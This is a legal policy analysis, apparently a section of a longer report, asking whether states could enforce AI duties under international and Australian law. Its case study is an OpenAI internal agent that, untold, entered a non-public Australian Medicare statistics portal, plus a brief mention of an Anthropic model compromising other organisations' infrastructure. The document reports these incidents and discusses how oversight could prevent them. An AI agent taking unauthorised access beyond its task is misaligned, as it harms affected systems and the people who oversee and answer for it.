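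Clear positions also become dangerous if other states rely on them for too long. Since 2023, the United States has endorsed some AI summit statements and refused to endorse others. None of these choices involved a legal duty, but a country that had based its AI policy on any one of them would have had to revise that policy quickly.

On balance, open disagreement helps governments handle incidents much more than it helps them make law. A government learns whom to call and what help not to expect. But open disagreement does not persuade a state that has decided to object, and a precise objection would protect that state from a testing rule if one ever formed.

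## Could a rule formed this way be enforced?

The OpenAI agent's access to Australian health statistics shows how far an injured state could get in enforcing a duty on AI, because OpenAI admitted what happened and its home state, the United States, is Australia's main security ally.

### What happened in Australia

In June 2026 OpenAI assigned an internal AI agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). On 18 June, US time, it entered a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some non-public data, though nobody had told it to break in. The government found no evidence that it had reached patients' records.

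OpenAI says it discovered the access on 11 August, 54 days later (Stone, 2026, *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*). On 10 September, the company emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, uses for public tip-offs. Staff noticed the email about 36 hours later, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

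Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public in New York on 23 September. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that he had told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of Australia's "extreme concern" and complained that the company had taken "way too long" to notify the government. He also described the incident in a UN speech, according to Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026). Five days later, OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and admitted that its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation.

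Australia does not appear to have accused the United States of breaking international law. Albanese directed his complaint at the company. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Terms of Reference* for a rapid review of the incident cover reporting requirements, Australian offences and penalties, and what AI firms should have to tell the government. They mention common global standards for incident reporting, but no claim against another state.

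Australia could have made a legal argument. In its 2017 cyber strategy, it said a state should take reasonable steps to stop an internationally wrongful act coming from its territory if it knows of the act and can end it. Australia had also signed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models two days before Albanese's announcement. He may have avoided a legal accusation because the harm was small and the alliance is important. Without a legal accusation, the incident adds very little to the evidence for a customary rule on AI agents.

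### Is the United States responsible for the agent's conduct?

Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state commits a wrongful act if conduct attributable to it breaches one of its obligations. A state is responsible for its ministries, armed forces and other organs, and for private bodies when they exercise public powers. It is responsible for other private conduct only if it instructed, directed or controlled that conduct, or later adopted it as its own.

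OpenAI is a private company, and the Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent* notes that there is no suggestion the US government ordered the intrusion. Licensing or regulating a company would not amount to controlling its agents. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the rebels. It still did not treat the rebels' violations as American acts, because Nicaragua had not proved that the United States had effective control of the operations in which they were committed. The US government's connection to OpenAI's test was far weaker than its connection to the rebels.

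A state can also become responsible for an act afterwards. When Iranian students seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, the Court attributed the occupation to Iran only from the point when Iran's leaders approved it and decided to continue it. The United States would be in a similar position only if it endorsed an agent's intrusion and helped keep it going.

The answer would be different if an American intelligence agency had run the agent. A state is responsible for its officials even when they exceed their instructions, and the law of state responsibility has no general requirement that the state intended the harm. Lawyers would probably treat the agent as a tool of the agency that ran it. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the agent "wasn't asked to" break in, but that would not excuse a government that had used it.

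### Did the United States fail to take reasonable care?

Because the agent's conduct is not attributable to the United States, Australia would have to show that the US government itself failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm or warn about it, and the dates make this difficult to show.

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack on 21 July. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, published a notice about the incident on 24 July, apparently unaware that an OpenAI agent had entered an Australian system five weeks earlier. On 30 July Anthropic reported that its model had compromised the infrastructure of three other organisations from a partner's test environment, according to Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*. From late July, a careful government could reasonably have told developers to check their records and restrict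 their agents. In June it had received warnings about such behaviour but did not yet have these public examples.

Australia would also struggle to show that the United States broke a duty to warn it. OpenAI knew about the access from 11 August, but a company's knowledge is not automatically its government's knowledge. In *Corfu Channel*, by contrast, Albania itself must have known about the mines. If OpenAI told no American official before it emailed Australia, the US government had no warning to pass on. California's reporting law probably would not have helped, because nobody was hurt and the access happened during internal training and testing.

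The harm was also probably too small to count as significant. Australia had to close the portal, investigate and move the data. It could argue that the access violated its sovereignty, but states disagree about whether copying data without causing damage is a violation. Australia would therefore probably lose a claim about the June access. Its claim would be much stronger if an American agent had disabled a water-treatment plant after the July disclosures.

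### What Australia would have to prove

A state that accuses another normally has to prove the facts. In *Corfu Channel*, the Court recognised that a victim may be unable to collect direct evidence inside another state's territory, so it let Britain rely more freely on inferences, as long as they left no room for reasonable doubt. Albania had kept a close watch on the channel, and its lookouts could have seen anyone laying the mines. American officials do not watch every private training run in the same way, so it would be harder to infer that they knew what an agent was doing.

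Australia would then have to show that the government's failure caused the damage. In 2007 the Court held that Serbia had broken its duty to try to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica, but awarded Bosnia no compensation because the evidence did not show that Serbian action would have prevented the killings. Similarly, even if Australia proved that the United States should have required tests, it might receive no money unless it could also show that the tests would have kept the agent out of the portal.

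### Which remedies would be available?

Australia could still take the first step, a diplomatic protest identifying the rule it thinks the United States broke. A long delay can sometimes imply that a state has dropped its claim, but a few months would not. In 1992 the Court allowed Nauru to pursue Australia over phosphate mining before Nauru's independence in 1968, although Nauru had not sued until 1989.

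If Australia proved a breach, it could demand that the United States stop any continuing violation, offer assurances against repetition and make reparation. Compensation might be modest. In 2018 the Court awarded Costa Rica about $379,000 of the roughly $6.7 million it had sought for Nicaragua's unlawful activities in a wetland. The Court held that a state generally cannot recover its officials' regular salaries, although it may recover the cost of extra staff. Much of Australia's response involved people the government would have paid anyway. Australia might value a formal admission that the United States should have supervised OpenAI more closely more than the money.

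Australia could also take a countermeasure, for example by temporarily withholding a benefit it owes the United States under a treaty. It would normally have to demand compliance and offer to negotiate first. The measure must be proportionate, aim to make the United States comply rather than to punish it, and end once it complies. If Australia were wrong about the original breach, its own response would be unlawful. This is a serious risk when the claim depends on what American officials knew about a private company's software.

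Countermeasures are available only against a responsible state, so they would not give Australia a right to attack OpenAI's computers. Unless it had promised otherwise, Australia could still refuse to buy the company's products or cancel meetings with American officials.

### Could a court hear the case?

The International Court of Justice could not decide a claim against the United States without American consent. The United States ended its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction in 1986, during Nicaragua's case against it. Australia has accepted the Court's jurisdiction, with conditions, but both states in a dispute must consent.

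States can consent to the Court's jurisdiction in advance by treaty, but no treaty gives the Court jurisdiction over American supervision of AI agents as such. Panels under the Australia–United States Free Trade Agreement can hear disputes about its trade commitments. Both countries also belong to the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, but disputes under it go to the Court or to arbitrators only if the states concerned agree.

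Australia could ask the General Assembly to request an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice, which does not need the United States' consent to give one. The Court gave one on the Chagos Islands in 2019, although Britain objected that the questions concerned its dispute with Mauritius. An opinion could clarify what governments must do about AI agents, but it would not bind the United States or award Australia compensation.

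### What would a prior declaration change?

Suppose the United States had declared in January 2026 that it would "ensure testing and control" of AI agents. A political declaration would give Australia no new legal claim. Australia could cite the declaration as evidence of what the United States considered reasonable, but it would still have to prove a failure of care.

A legally binding version with the same wording might not help much more. In 2011 the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea considered a treaty that makes states responsible for "ensuring" that companies they sponsor follow the rules on seabed mining. It held that a state must use adequate means and its best possible efforts, but need not guarantee that every company complies. The United States could argue that its duty regarding AI developers is limited in the same way.

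A more precise promise would help Australia:

> "We undertake towards all states, as an obligation under international law, that we will not permit a developer in our territory to connect an AI agent to the internet, including during internal training and testing, until a body independent of the developer has tested it for unauthorised access and confirmed that the developer can stop it. We will make developers report unauthorised access to foreign computers to us within 72 hours of discovering it, and we will warn the affected state within a further 24 hours."

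The two versions of the case compare as follows:

| | No prior declaration | The precise, binding declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility for the agent's own conduct | Not attributable to the United States | Not attributable to the United States |
| Possible American breach | Failure to take reasonable care | Permitting an untested or uncontrollable agent, not requiring reports, or failing to pass one on |
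| Knowledge of the danger | Australia must show that the United States knew or should have known | Not needed for a breach of the testing promise |
| Amount of harm | Must be significant under the no-harm duty | Does not affect whether there was a breach, but limits compensation |
| Countermeasures | Hard to justify | Easier to justify, within the usual limits |
| International court | Needs American consent | Still needs American consent |

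Australia could win much more easily with the declaration, because it would only have to show that the United States had allowed an agent online without the promised test. If the independent body had tested the agent and wrongly found it safe, the United States would have kept its promise, and Australia would have to rely on the general duty of care instead.

Under the reporting clause, OpenAI would have had until 14 August to tell the US government, and Australia should have received a warning by 15 August, 26 days before the email. If the United States had never made reporting compulsory, it would have broken its promise regardless of what it knew.

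The promise alone would not give Australia a court in which to enforce it. A state that wanted others to trust its AI pledge could accept the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction over disputes about that pledge only, as Egypt did in 1957 for certain disputes about its Suez Canal declaration. The United States is unlikely to do this, but a smaller country with frontier developers might.

### What if the developer holds the evidence?

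Australia depended on OpenAI to learn about the incident because its own agencies had not detected the access. Officials were not confident they knew what the agent had done until the company gave them a technical briefing on 22 September. OpenAI had found the incident by reviewing records from "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) reports that the company later notified Australia about a sixth government site.

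At a parliamentary hearing in October, Anthropic said a review of its own transcripts had found no unauthorised interactions with Australian government systems. The company may well be right, but such an assurance is weak evidence unless outsiders can check how many records it kept, which ones it searched and what it searched for.

Complete logs can show which computers an agent contacted and when, but they do not fully explain why. An agent's written reasoning may omit something that influenced it, and researchers cannot yet reliably reconstruct its reasons from its internal activity. Australia would not need to know those reasons to prove that the agent entered the portal, but it might need them to prove that the developer or the US government should have foreseen the entry and that a particular safeguard would have worked.

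The International Court of Justice could do little if the logs were missing. It can ask states for documents but cannot order a private company to produce them. A state's refusal to hand over documents may not help its opponent either. In *Corfu Channel*, Britain withheld naval orders, saying they were secret, and the judges declined to draw any conclusion from the refusal.

Compulsory incident reports would establish when the developer discovered a problem and when its government learned of it. For the reports to be useful as evidence, they would also need to identify the affected systems, and the developer would have to preserve its logs. PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* called the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate and recommended that Australia consider mandatory, time-bound reporting. Australia would also have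 to fix its own procedures, because a deadline for the developer achieves less if the report doesn't promptly reach the right officials.

Independent evaluation would provide a record from before the incident. If outside experts had seen an agent ignore access restrictions in tests and the government had let it go online anyway, Australia could show that the danger was foreseeable and that officials had a chance to act. But a rule requiring tests only before public release would not have covered the internal agent in the Medicare incident. Evaluators would need access to internal systems before the developer connected them to the internet.

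International experts can also compile evidence. The UN's scientific panel on AI published an account of the Hugging Face incident in September, as the Center on International Cooperation notes. A similar body could help small states compare incidents if it had access to more than the companies' own summaries.

### Can domestic authorities do better?

Australia can regulate OpenAI without attributing the agent's conduct to the United States. Albanese said the inquiry into the incident would examine possible criminal charges. Australian computer offences generally require intention or knowledge, which is hard to prove if nobody at the company wanted the agent to enter the portal. In November, a journalist asked Albanese whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, and he did not answer directly.

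The rapid review suggested a "failure to prevent" offence to deal with this problem. A company would commit the offence if its model engaged in harmful conduct that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). This standard closely resembles due diligence in international law, but a prosecutor would have to examine the company's precautions rather than its government's.

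Australia also plans to create an AI safety regulator. The regulator could impose significant penalties on companies that break safety rules, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cyber incidents quickly. These duties would apply to frontier AI companies operating in Australia, according to Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm*. The government intends to introduce the legislation in 2027, so it is too early to tell whether companies will obey.

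An Australian court could also face practical limits if a company kept its staff, money and logs abroad. Australian police can ask American authorities to preserve and obtain computer data under the Budapest Convention. Australia could instead sue OpenAI in an American court, where the company has assets and the rules on disclosing evidence are broad. Australia would need a claim under American law, but not the US government's consent. State immunity would make it hard for Australia to sue the US government in an Australian court.

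#### Market access

A country has more influence over a developer that wants to do business there. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can restrict access to a model. Australia has a much smaller market but could still make independent checks a condition of government contracts. To "maximise leverage", PM&C recommends encouraging developers to set up research and safety work in Australia. Data centres could also provide leverage. The incident increased scrutiny of applications to build them, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026).

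Restricting market access is a strong way to enforce rules because a regulator can refuse a product until the developer provides the required test results, without having to prove that another state broke the law. But a government might hesitate to exclude a model that its hospitals or armed forces rely on, and the United States might retaliate on behalf of an American company. A developer's internal agent can also reach computers in a country where the developer sells nothing.

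### Does naming the violator change its conduct?

The best evidence that public accusations can restrain cyber operations comes from the United States and China. In May 2014 US prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with stealing commercial secrets. In September 2015, after Washington threatened sanctions, Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support such theft for commercial advantage. The security company FireEye reported in *Redline Drawn* (2016) that successful intrusions by the China-based groups it tracked had fallen since mid-2014.

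The accusations may have contributed to this fall, but there were other likely causes. China was reorganising its armed forces, and some hackers may have become harder to detect. The decline also began more than a year before the two presidents reached their agreement. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it.

Other cases are less encouraging. Russian military intelligence continued its cyber operations after the United States charged twelve of its officers in 2018 over the theft of Democratic Party emails. Albania cut diplomatic relations with Iran over a cyberattack in 2022, and within days it blamed Iran for another, on police systems. Nobody can know how many operations would have happened without the accusations, but accusing a state has not reliably stopped it. Accusations seem more likely to work when they come with consequences the accused wants to avoid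 and a specific demand it can meet.

A company with customers and regulators may respond more readily than an intelligence service. OpenAI apologised and sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, to the October hearing, though Altman did not attend. Kwon said the company had introduced new measures to prevent a repeat (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). But OpenAI had announced a new framework for investigating and disclosing such incidents the week before Albanese spoke publicly, so his accusation cannot explain that part of its response. It is too early to tell whether OpenAI's agents behave better.

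Public accusations could also discourage the disclosures that make them possible. OpenAI found and reported the incident, though late and badly, and Australia might never have detected it otherwise. If regulators punished every disclosure as severely as concealment, companies would have less reason to look through old records. Lower penalties for prompt and complete reports, and much higher ones for hiding an incident, would avoid some of this problem.

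### Which norms are specific enough to enforce?

A duty to warn another state about a known, specific danger is the most enforceable of the international norms proposed for AI. A court could ask when the government learned of the danger, whether it could identify the state at risk, and when it sent a warning.

The duty to take reasonable steps against serious harm abroad is specific enough to identify an obvious failure, such as letting an agent stay online after tests showed that it attacks infrastructure. But it is too general to settle whether a developer needed to run one more test or whether a government should have given its regulator a larger budget.

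Domestic authorities can readily enforce incident reporting once the law defines an incident, sets a deadline and names the office that receives reports. They can also enforce independent testing if the law specifies which models or agents must be tested, when, for what dangers and by whom. Another state could not yet rely on customary international law to enforce either requirement, and would need a treaty or a binding promise.

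"Human control" is too vague to enforce on its own. OpenAI's staff chose the task in the Medicare case and could presumably have shut the agent down, so the company might claim that humans were in control throughout. An enforceable rule would have to be more specific. For example, it could require developers to block an agent from the internet unless someone is monitoring it and can stop it immediately. Investigators could then check whether anyone was monitoring the agent on 18 June.
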